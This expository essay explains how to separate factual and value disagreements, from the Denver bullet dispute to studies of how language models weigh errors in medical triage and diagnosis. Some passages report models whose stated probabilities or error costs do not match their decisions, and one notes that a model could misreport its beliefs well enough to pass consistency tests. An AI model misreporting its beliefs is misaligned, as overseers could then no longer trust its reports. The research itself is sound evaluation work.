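The best-known success of decomposition came from a dispute over police ammunition. In the mid-1970s the Denver police wanted to stop armed attackers more reliably by replacing their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, which expands when it hits the body. Opponents, including civil-liberties campaigners, objected that hollow points caused worse injuries, and a proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them.

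The psychologist Kenneth Hammond had long argued that people who want the same outcome can still be in conflict. Dhami and Mumpower quote a list in which he and a co-author wrote that people disagree about the facts, the future, values and what to do. The arguments in Denver had mixed these together. Each side backed a particular bullet, which forced council members to judge ballistics and allowed ballistics experts to judge public policy.

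Hammond and Leonard Adelman described their solution in "Science, Values, and Human Judgment" (*Science*, 1976). They gave each group only the part of the question it was qualified to answer. Specialists in ballistics and medicine rated the available bullets on how well they would stop an attacker, how severely they would injure the person hit, and how much they would endanger bystanders, but did not say which bullet the police should use.

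City officials and representatives of the interested groups supplied the values. They judged how acceptable various hypothetical bullets would be, each with a different mix of the three properties, and the researchers worked out from these judgments how much weight each person gave to each property. The final calculation gave the three properties equal weight. Each bullet's score was

*score* = ⅓ × *stopping power* + ⅓ × *low injury* + ⅓ × *low danger to bystanders*,

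with the specialists' ratings on a common scale.

The bullet that came out best was a hollow point, though not the one the police had first proposed. The specialists rated it more effective at stopping attackers than the old standard bullet and less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

Denver was lucky to find a bullet that beat the old one on every property, because such a bullet is better whatever weights people choose. The parties still needed weights to choose among the new bullets, but they could reject the old one without agreeing on them. In the school case, closing helps patients but harms pupils, so the weights matter. The analyst might still look for a third option, such as closing only the secondary schools, that both sides prefer to their own first choice.

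The method also left out some objections. Treaties have long banned expanding bullets in war, and a citizen who opposed police use of them for that reason could not have expressed that objection by weighting stopping power, injury or danger to bystanders. Choosing which properties to rate is therefore partly a judgment about which concerns count. Setting equal weights was also a value judgment, because it determined whose priorities would prevail when people's weights differed.

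### Premises in three debates about AI

Hammond and Adelman could question the people involved. Koçak and colleagues wanted a method that needs only a record of what people have said, and they tested it on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Their corpus covers nearly all episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, then separately read each summary and listed the guest's conclusions, the premises for each conclusion, the type of each premise, and whether the guest had stated it. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, about three-quarters of which depended on at least one unstated premise.

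The guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, 39.7% of their definitional ones and 32.3% of their causal ones, but only about 9% of their factual premises and 5% of their forecasts. So anyone working from a text will have to supply value premises far more often than facts, as with the panel's report on schools. These percentages cover only the unstated premises that the models identified, so they would miss a value so widely shared that no model identified it.

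Koçak and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists on whether AI threatens human existence and how it will affect jobs and human relationships. They first used the models to check, for each pair of arguments, whether one person could hold both conclusions. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships, so most of the apparent opponents in the last two debates were making claims that could both be true.

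In the conflicting pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other. They classed a disagreement as a root if settling the others would not resolve it. The table shows the average share of each type among a pair's root disagreements.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk (%) | Jobs (%) | Human relationships (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Forecast | 25.7 | 47.8 | 10.7 |
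| Factual | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Evaluative | 11.1 | 6.7 | 29.6 |
| Definitional | 4.0 | under 1 | 10.4 |

Guests often cited current facts but less often disagreed about them. In the debate on existential risk, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the root disagreements. If disagreements between an AI and experts follow the same pattern, checking the facts that each side cites will often miss the source of the dispute.

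The jobs debate involves both empirical and value disagreements. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ over two causal questions, whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy. They also differ over whether the change is desirable on balance and whether it calls for urgent action even if most people benefit. Evidence could help answer the causal questions, but Altman and Dalio might agree on the answers and still differ about what society owes those who lose their jobs.

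In the debate on relationships, a larger share of the root disagreements are about values than in the other two debates. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of an AI companion company, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the reductions she has measured, but he doubts that relief from an artificial companion counts as the good she is trying to measure. Another loneliness survey would therefore not persuade him.

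However, Koçak and colleagues overstate how much this debate is about values and definitions rather than what AI will do. Causal questions are still the largest source of root disagreement. Evaluative premises make up 25.7% of all premises in the debate and 29.6% of the roots, a difference of only four percentage points. With just 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions in the debate, the uncertainty around that difference runs from about -9 to +17 points. Guests do discuss values more when the subject is relationships, but these data can't show that values cause a disproportionate share of the disagreement.

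There are also reasons to be cautious about the labels. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. They had first written their own versions, which makes their check stronger than a simple review. But they checked only the extraction, not the later steps, in which the models matched conflicting premises and picked out the roots. The main evidence that those steps are reliable is that the models agreed with one another. DeepSeek and Claude both found 69% to 74% of the conflicts, depending on the debate, and gave the same type to 83% to 87% of those.

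As with the economists' votes, agreement between models offers limited reassurance. It offers even less when one side of the dispute is a model, because similar systems would then be judging their own dispute. A hospital or city council using this method on a disagreement between an AI and experts would do better to have people label at least a sample of the premises, without knowing which side each came from.

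The podcast guests were also individuals invited to talk at length, so their views don't amount to an expert consensus. Most of the pairs never debated each other, and in a real exchange they might have dropped some premises and defended others. Koçak and colleagues do cite independent support for their main finding. In a separate project, experts who disagreed about AI risk discussed it for months, and their disagreements were also mainly about causal models and forecasts, not moral values. Knowing the source of their disagreement hardly brought their views closer together.

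### Several lists can fit one text

The doctoral students checked two versions of the output. In the first, from November 2025, the models extracted 109 arguments from the 30 summaries, and in the second, from June 2026, they extracted 200. The students preferred the second, but the summaries didn't determine how many arguments they contained. One student had listed the claim that AI would concentrate wealth and power as a separate conclusion of the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The models had made it a premise for his conclusion that debates about aligning very advanced AI are a distraction. The student thought both readings were reasonable. They could still lead to different root disagreements, because the claim about wealth and power is a conclusion in one and a premise in the other.

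Unstated premises leave even more room. The panel's report would support its recommendation equally well if the panel thought that

- finding beds for 100 patients is worth four weeks of lessons, or
- no amount of schooling justifies leaving a patient without a bed, or
- a public-health panel should protect the hospitals and let the education department speak for pupils.

These premises lead to the same recommendation on the panel's own figures, but they can lead to different ones if the figures change. If closing the schools would find a bed for just one patient, a panel that held the second premise would still have to close them, while a panel that held the first could keep them open. The third premise is a view about the panel's job, and members who hold it might personally prefer to keep the schools open.

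Koçak and colleagues supply whatever premises a speaker would need for a coherent argument, which often leaves several candidates. A sensible rule is to supply the weakest premise that makes the argument work, here the one about 100 patients, and to attribute a stronger one only if other answers support it. The analyst can ask a living panel which premise it holds, or vary the figures given to an AI and see which premise best predicts its recommendations.

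In Hammond's account, as Dhami and Mumpower describe it, two judges may give a factor different weights, disagree about how a change in it affects the result, or combine the factors by different rules. For example, the AI and the panel might give the same weight to four weeks of missed lessons, but the AI might think a fifth week does more harm than the first while the panel counts every week the same. A list that says only "lessons matter" would hide this difference.

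Members of a panel, like the two economists, can agree on a recommendation for different reasons. Dhami and Mumpower use the term "false agreement" for cases where people apply different rules but reach similar judgments because the factors they rely on usually occur together. An AI that accepted the reasoning of half the panel might appear to contradict the whole panel, so the analyst should question the members separately before comparing them with the AI.

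An AI's explanation needs similar care. Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons speakers give may not be the ones that formed their opinion, and the same is true of a model. If the AI says it wants the schools open for the sake of the poorest pupils, but gives the same recommendation when told that those pupils will catch up, the premise about poor pupils is part of its explanation but did not produce the recommendation.

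### When values shape beliefs about the facts

Even an accurate list of the empirical and value premises can mislead if it treats them as independent. Stevenson observed that people's attitudes help determine which beliefs are relevant. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and others have found that values also affect which facts people believe.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked why members of the public disagree so sharply about facts on which scientists largely agree. They proposed that people tend to form beliefs about risk that suit their values. In their experiment, participants read about an author with impressive academic credentials and an excerpt from the author's book on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. The excerpt stressed the risks for some participants and played them down for others. Participants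 then said whether they considered the author an expert.

The credentials were the same in both versions, but participants' answers depended on whether the author's position suited their outlook. People who favoured social hierarchy and individual self-reliance were more likely to accept the climate author as an expert if the excerpt played down the risk, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility were more likely to do so if it stressed the risk.

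A premise list would correctly record the content of a dispute between two such people as factual. But it would wrongly suggest that a report from a qualified scientist would settle it, since each of them would judge the scientist's qualifications partly by the report's conclusion. In the school case, panel members who dislike keeping children at home might be quicker to find faults in a study showing that closures work. The analyst can guard against this by asking both sides, before anyone knows the result, which study they would trust and what finding would change their minds.

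People may judge experts partly by their conclusions and still move towards a consensus when they hear of one. Kahan later criticised an experiment that told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, and van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that the message did change key beliefs. Kahan and colleagues also studied the general public, so their results don't show that a panel of epidemiologists reads studies the same way. The pro-intervention lean that Lee and colleagues found in language models resembles the pattern in people, but the models may have picked it up from their training text without having any values of their own.

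### Standards inside empirical premises

Some premises look empirical but contain a judgment about how much is enough, as "suspicious" did in the biopsy case. The panel might write that "closing schools works" and the AI that it "does not work" when both expect that closing them would mean beds for 30 more patients. Under Koçak and colleagues' labels, this would probably count as a causal disagreement. The analyst can avoid that mistake by dropping "works", as in Chalmers's test, and asking separately whether 30 more patients is enough to matter. The same method applies to words such as "safe" and "severe", and words that praise or condemn as well as describe raise further problems.

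A standard may also be hidden in what counts as proof. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines someone claiming that apple juice harms people who drink five gallons of it a year. The two sides take the claim to a science court, a proposed body of scientists that would rule on the facts in public controversies. Mazur points out that demonstrating that something has no effect is inherently difficult. Since the judges cannot wait for proof that apple juice is harmless, they have to decide how much evidence of harm is enough and what to conclude if there is little evidence either way. Reasonable judges could differ on both points after reading the same studies. Likewise, if the AI writes that "there is no evidence that closing schools harms older pupils", the analyst should ask how many good studies have looked for such harm.

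Koçak and colleagues' example from the debate on existential risk may contain a hidden standard. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are overstated and that engineers can manage them by improving AI gradually, as they did with jet engines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of an AI far more intelligent than people. The models traced their dispute to a forecast, a causal claim and a factual claim, and Koçak and colleagues conclude that it is not a clash of values, since both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

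However, someone could accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and still call the risk manageable, much as passengers accept that no jet engine is perfectly safe. They would need only a value premise about how much remaining risk is tolerable. On this reading, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about that premise, which the list of roots leaves out. Some of the labels may still be right, because the two also make incompatible forecasts about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually, and LeCun might reject a small risk of extinction as firmly as Yampolskiy does. To find out whether they differ on how much risk is tolerable, someone would have to give both men the same probability of catastrophe and ask whether they would accept it.

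Values also affect which evidence exists. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who rejects the ideal of value-free science, notes that even its defenders usually allow ethical values to limit research methods, especially in studies of human subjects. Researchers could not expose randomly chosen classes to a dangerous infection to see how fast it spread, so the AI and the panel would have to estimate the effect of closing schools mostly by comparing places that closed them with places that did not. Those places may have differed in many other ways.

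## Separating probability estimates from the costs assigned to errors

Each side of the school dispute had six premises, but a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty may need only two. For the decision whether to order the biopsy, these are the probability that the nodule is cancer and how much worse it would be to miss a cancer than to order a needless biopsy. Researchers have recently tried this decomposition on language models.

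### From an error-cost ratio to a threshold

Waiting is a missed case, or false negative, if the nodule is cancer. A biopsy is a false alarm, or false positive, if the nodule is harmless. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed case cost *r*, the error-cost ratio, and let *p* be the probability of cancer. On average,

- waiting costs *p* × *r*, and
- a biopsy costs (1 − *p*) × 1.

Someone who wants the lowest average cost orders the biopsy when *pr* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

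*p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad (*r* = 1), 20% if a missed case is four times as bad, and 5% if it is 19 times as bad.

Suppose the AI and the panel both estimate a 12% chance that a nodule is cancer. The panel considers a missed cancer 4 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (*r* = 4). It calculates an expected harm of 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 for waiting and 0.88 for a biopsy, so it waits. The AI uses *r* = 19, which raises the expected harm of waiting to 2.28, so it recommends the biopsy. They agree on the probability, so their disagreement is in attitude. Now suppose both use *r* = 4 but the AI estimates a 30% chance of cancer. Its expected harm is 1.2 for waiting and 0.7 for a biopsy, so it again recommends the biopsy, but the disagreement is now in belief.

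Often both numbers will differ. The analyst can then combine one side's estimate with the other's ratio and see what recommendation results.

| Panel | AI | AI's estimate with panel's ratio | Panel's estimate with AI's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, *r* = 4: wait | 12%, *r* = 19: biopsy | Wait | Biopsy |
| 12%, *r* = 4: wait | 30%, *r* = 4: biopsy | Biopsy | Wait |
| 12%, *r* = 4: wait | 30%, *r* = 19: biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy |
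| 8%, *r* = 4: wait | 15%, *r* = 9: biopsy | Wait | Wait |

In each of the first two rows, the AI and the experts disagree about only one number. In the third, either of the AI's numbers is enough to justify a biopsy, so persuading it that the chance of cancer is only 12% would not change its recommendation. In the fourth, the AI would recommend waiting if it gave up either number. An analyst can say which changes of mind would end such a dispute, but it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it is about values.

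Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that a threshold on the probability is the best rule for any decision of this kind, provided that the right choice is always better than the wrong one. They also show that the costs of the four outcomes (biopsy or waiting, with or without cancer) reduce to a single number, which depends on how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one for a patient with cancer, compared with the same difference for a patient without it.

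The error-cost ratio therefore depends on factual beliefs as well as values. How much worse waiting is for a patient with cancer depends on how fast such cancers spread. The AI might have a ratio of 19 because it thinks a few months' delay is often fatal, even if it cares about survival exactly as much as the panel does. Before attributing the ratio to attitude, the analyst should ask both sides what they expect to happen in each of the four outcomes. The ratio can also vary between patients, so the threshold should be higher for one whose other lung is badly damaged.

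### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory makes the same distinction for judgments about many patients. It separates sensitivity, also called discrimination, from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone tells patients with cancer from patients without it, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before acting.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H* (the share of patients with cancer who get a biopsy) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share without cancer who get one):

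*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose the AI orders biopsies for 98% of patients with cancer and 50% of those without, while the panel orders them for 50% and 2%, respectively. Both have a *d′* of about 2, but the AI's criterion is about −1 and the panel's is about +1, so the AI is much more willing to order a biopsy on the same evidence.

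A single accuracy score can hide this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to use a software tool. The models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most questions, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also trained four models further, which shifted their criterion without significantly changing their sensitivity.

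It is tempting to read sensitivity as belief and the criterion as attitude, but the criterion also reflects beliefs about how common cancer is. For someone who minimises average cost, and in the simplest version of the theory, it works out at

*c* = [ln((1 − *b*)/*b*) − ln *r*] / *d′*,

where *b* is the share of such patients they think have cancer. An AI with *r* = 19 that thinks 10% of these nodules are cancerous has about the same criterion as one with *r* = 4 that thinks 35% are.

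A language model's criterion can also reflect quirks that are neither beliefs nor values. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options moved models' criteria by 0.78 on average and their sensitivity by only 0.16. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models for a preference for the word "No" and found that four seemed reluctant to act mainly because of that preference.

### An AI that sent home emergencies

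Signal detection theory has helped explain a divergence between an AI and experts. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people on whether to seek care. In that test, the service recognised only about 48% of the cases that physicians considered clear emergencies, and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department.

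They could no longer query that version of the service, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, and several others. They asked each model how likely each patient was to need emergency care, then calculated how many emergencies the model would catch and how many unnecessary referrals it would make at every possible threshold. The area under the resulting curve is the chance that the model rates a random emergency as more urgent than a random non-emergency. This area was between 0.95 and 0.99 for all the models.

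The models could tell emergencies from other cases, which suggests that the service behaved as if its threshold for referral was too high. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

However, the threshold does not explain the whole divergence. The service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, so some other failure must have contributed. The improvement is also a little better than a lower threshold alone would usually produce, since lowering a threshold tends to add some referrals. The instruction may also have made GPT-5-mini's decisions follow its estimates more closely.

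The default cost ratios varied with the model and with how much it reasoned, so a hospital that deploys a model without stating a ratio accepts the default without knowing what it is. Stating a ratio helped most with the GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved toward the requested ratio but fell short of it, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1.

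### Estimating a model's costs from its decisions

The triage study's method comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They first ask a model how likely a patient is to have some condition. Then, in a separate conversation so that neither answer can influence the other, they give it the same clinical details and ask it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

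Deferring also has a cost, so there are two probability thresholds. For example, if a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.3, the choice with the lowest expected cost is to rule the condition out when its probability is below 7.5%, diagnose it above 70% and defer in between.

The researchers then look for the costs that best explain the model's decisions. They allow for some inconsistency by assuming that the model chooses option *a* with probability

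Pr(*a*) = exp(−*L*ₐ) / Σ exp(−*L*),

where *L*ₐ is the average cost of option *a* given the probability the model reported, and the sum covers all three options. Cheaper options are more likely but not certain. This yields only the ratios between the costs, because doubling every cost and the amount of randomness would leave the choices unchanged.

They tested the method on four diagnosis tasks: heart disease from electrocardiogram records, diabetes from public health data, and fever and crying in children from probability models that a clinician specified. The language models were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all of which now have more capable successors.

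The consistency score is the percentage of decisions that match the option with the lowest expected cost, given the model's costs and the relevant probability. The first column of results uses the costs each model said it would apply. The other columns use costs fitted to each model's decisions, made either without extra help or after the researchers added something to the prompt.

| Model | Stated costs (%) | Fitted costs (%) | Fitted, own probability in prompt (%) | Fitted, true probability in prompt (%) | Fitted, costs in prompt (%) |
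|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 73.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 76.7 |

The fitted costs account for 61% to 82% of the decisions the models made without help. That share is substantial but less impressive than it sounds, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost close to zero fits such behaviour but shows little about how the model would trade a missed case against a false alarm.

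All the models tended to exaggerate how much more heavily they weighed a missed case than a false alarm, and asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general did not reliably help. So the hospital should not rely on the AI's own answer about whether it weighs a missed cancer more heavily than the panel does.

### Changing the costs or changing the probability

If a model's beliefs were separate from the costs it assigns to errors, changing one would not change the other. Yamin and colleagues tested this in the diagnosis tasks by giving the models either new costs or better probabilities.

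Stating the costs in the prompt usually moved a model's fitted ratios in the right direction, though some moved too little and others too far. GPT-5's ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's ratios did so most often.

The researchers also predicted how much each instruction should reduce the cost of a model's errors, assuming that the model fully adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions, and the correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used the costs the model had actually adopted. Most of the prediction error therefore came from models only partly following the instruction, and the assumption that their beliefs stayed fixed worked well.

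The results were less clear when the researchers gave models the true probability for each patient. The researchers predicted the improvement by assuming that the models' costs would stay the same, but those predictions had a slight negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 only when they re-estimated the costs as well. Given a probability, the models deferred less often, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring.

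The same thing happened when the researchers gave a model its own earlier estimate, which added no information about the patient. A hospital that corrects the AI's estimated probability of cancer may therefore also change how the AI weighs errors. If the AI still disagrees with the panel after the correction, the analyst should re-estimate the costs it assigns to errors, because the old ones may no longer apply.

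### Whether the reported probability is the one that matters

Fitted costs are only as reliable as the probabilities used to fit them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues had already tested, on the same tasks and models, whether the probability a model reports could be the belief behind its decision. They used two tests that a genuine belief should pass.

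First, the reported probability should reflect all the relevant information the AI has about the outcome. Suppose the AI reports 12% for every nodule but recommends biopsies only for those with ragged edges, which turn out to be cancerous more often. The AI has then used information that its 12% leaves out. An analyst who trusts the 12% might mistake part of a difference in belief for a difference in attitude.

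All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, mostly by modest amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The second test is whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six were inconclusive, and Llama 4 Scout failed on the fever task. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from a decision-maker who really holds the reported beliefs. A model that misreported its beliefs cleverly enough could also pass both tests.

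More recent models come closer to the ideal. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney-disease screening, the social-deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred for each case predicted the answers well, and the model's reported probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power.

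Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. The error-cost ratios they tested included 4 and 19, as in the biopsy case. Weaker models often used different thresholds for different descriptions, and many required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose decisions were also closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

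Even when an AI reports its belief accurately and the hospital has fixed the costs, its recommendation may not follow from that belief and those costs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by splitting the extra cost of a bad decision into two parts. Suppose the true probability of cancer is 30% and *r* = 4, so that waiting costs 1.2 and a biopsy 0.7. If the AI reports 12% and waits, the extra 0.5 comes from its belief. If it reports 30% and still waits, the extra 0.5 comes from failing to act on its belief.

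On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors of either kind that led to losses. As the problems became harder, inaccurate beliefs caused most of the losses among models that had done well on the easy ones. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 chose the option implied by its probability only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers supplied the probability. An AI that departs from the panel for this reason has made a mistake in applying the costs, and recording the departure as a disagreement in attitude would attribute to it a view it does not hold.

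### Can anyone report a probability without judging costs?

All these methods assume that an expert or an AI can supply a probability without considering how serious errors would be. Philosophers of science have disputed this since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

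Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. If the panel writes that the nodule "is benign", it has in effect applied a threshold without mentioning one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who must act assign their own costs to errors. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different costs, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. Given a 12% estimate of the chance of cancer, a patient who dreads cancer and a patient who dreads needles can each apply their own threshold, whereas the label "benign" reflects a single threshold for both.

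Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 12%, and must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 12% confident of something is not the same as accepting a further hypothesis about one's confidence.

That answer seems right about a person's private confidence, but less so about a number in a report. Before the panel can publish 12%, someone has to choose which past patients to compare this one with, decide whether a blurred scan shows growth, and decide when to stop looking for data. Heather Douglas applies Rudner's argument to these steps. In her example, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats disagreed over which liver slides showed tumours. How they should class a borderline slide depends partly on whether it would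 be worse to overstate the danger or to understate it.

Rudner and Douglas are probably right that no published estimate is entirely free of such judgments, but often they will not affect the decision. The AI's threshold for a biopsy is 5% and the panel's is 20%, so they will disagree at any shared estimate between those figures. If a different reading of the blurred scan moved the estimate from 10% to 14%, neither recommendation would change. If it moved the estimate from 18% to 22%, the panel would switch to recommending a biopsy, and the analyst would need to know why the radiologist chose that reading.

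### Asking an AI for probabilities

It is reasonable to ask an AI to follow Jeffrey's division of labour, and easy to test whether it does. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models to estimate the probability of events in 20 fields, such as whether a particular student would drop out of university. They then gave the models the same evidence along with the costs of each error. The costs had no bearing on whether the events would happen, but the models' estimates moved by an average of roughly 16 to 24 percentage points when they answered directly, after allowing for random variation.

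These shifts don't support Rudner's argument, in which a scientist has good reason to adjust the standard of evidence. They more likely came from confusion, since between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions also contradicted the probability given in the same answer. Further training reduced the shifts to between 2 and 12 points. Larger models seem less prone to the problem. In the four diagnosis tasks, mentioning costs changed the estimates of GPT-5 with high reasoning only slightly more than repeating the question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's about twice as much.

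The hospital should therefore ask the AI for the probability of cancer before mentioning costs, then ask again with the costs included. If the two answers differ by much more than repeated answers to the same question do, the AI's estimate may not be purely a report of belief.

The question should also be about an event that someone can check. The question in the triage study was how likely a patient was to "need emergency care", but whether someone needs it depends partly on how much risk justifies the trip. The physicians were unsure about 384 of the original 960 cases, in which the patient needed prompt attention but perhaps not an emergency department. A model's estimate for such a patient may include a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be. Asking "How likely is this patient to die or need surgery within two days?" would leave less room for that judgment.

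If the hospital has not said how it weighs the two errors, the AI can report its estimate and say that it needs the costs of both errors to recommend anything. Yamin and colleagues tested this with the small models by replacing one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the problems. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, 11% to 43% of the time. After training, all six did so at least 85% of the time.

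## Why decisions alone do not show which part differs

Those methods need an AI that states a probability. A hospital auditing last year's cases may have only the scans and the recommendations. If the AI follows the threshold rule, the hospital cannot tell from these records, however many cases they cover, whether the AI overestimates the chance of cancer or cares more than the panel does about missing one.

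### Two AIs that recommend the same biopsies

The probability that a nodule is cancer depends on how common cancer is among such patients and on what the scan shows. Statisticians express the first as prior odds, the ratio of cancerous to harmless nodules. They express the second as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a scan like this comes from a cancerous nodule than from a harmless one. Multiplying the two gives the odds of cancer after the scan, *p*/(1 − *p*). The threshold rule, *p* > 1/(1 + *r*), requires these odds to exceed 1/*r*, so it recommends a biopsy when

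*likelihood ratio* × *prior odds* × *r* > 1.

Suppose the panel thinks there is one cancer for every 20 harmless nodules and uses *r* = 4. One AI uses the same *r* but overstates the prior odds fourfold, assuming one cancer for every five harmless nodules. Another AI uses the panel's prior odds but counts a missed cancer four times as heavily as the panel does. The last three columns show how each evaluates a scan with a likelihood ratio of 2.

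| | Prior odds | *r* | Likelihood ratio needed for a biopsy | Probability of cancer | Threshold | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1 to 20 | 4 | 5 | 9% | 20% | Wait |
| AI with higher prior odds | 1 to 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 29% | 20% | Biopsy |
| AI with higher *r* | 1 to 20 | 16 | 1.25 | 9% | 6% | Biopsy |

The first AI disagrees with the panel in belief and the second in attitude. Both recommend a biopsy exactly when a scan's likelihood ratio is above 1.25, so their records would be identical even after a million patients. An AI that read every scan as four times as suspicious as it was would also produce the same record. The difference matters to the hospital because local figures on how common cancer is should correct the first AI but would not change the second's recommendations.

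In the standard theory of decisions between two options, a decision depends on both how likely each outcome is and how bad each error would be, so people who differ on both can still make the same decision. According to *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024), new evidence should change a decision when its likelihood ratio reaches the relative seriousness of the errors divided by the prior odds. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) combines the same two factors in a single threshold and notes that people often have to guess at both. It suggests that they can set the threshold to 1, as if both outcomes were equally likely and both errors equally bad. But a threshold of 1 also fits someone who thinks cancer is rare and considers missing it much worse than a false alarm.

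If the hospital knows how often the AI recommends a biopsy but not for which scans, it can learn even less. *Revealed Information* (2024) shows that, for choices such as whether to reject a hypothesis, the frequency of an action narrows the prior belief to a range. The whole range moves down as the action becomes more attractive. A given biopsy rate could therefore come from an AI that estimates cancer is common, or from one that estimates it is rarer but gives more weight to not missing it.

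### When an outcome changes what money is worth

Economists face the same ambiguity when they infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts a standard example. A man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must put the chance of continued paralysis at 10%, since a 10% chance of gaining $90,000 balances a 90% chance of losing $10,000.

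But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If money would be worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies that she puts the chance of paralysis at 25%, and if it would be worth nine times as much, at 50%. Economists call her utility state-dependent because the value she places on a sum of money depends on the state of the world.

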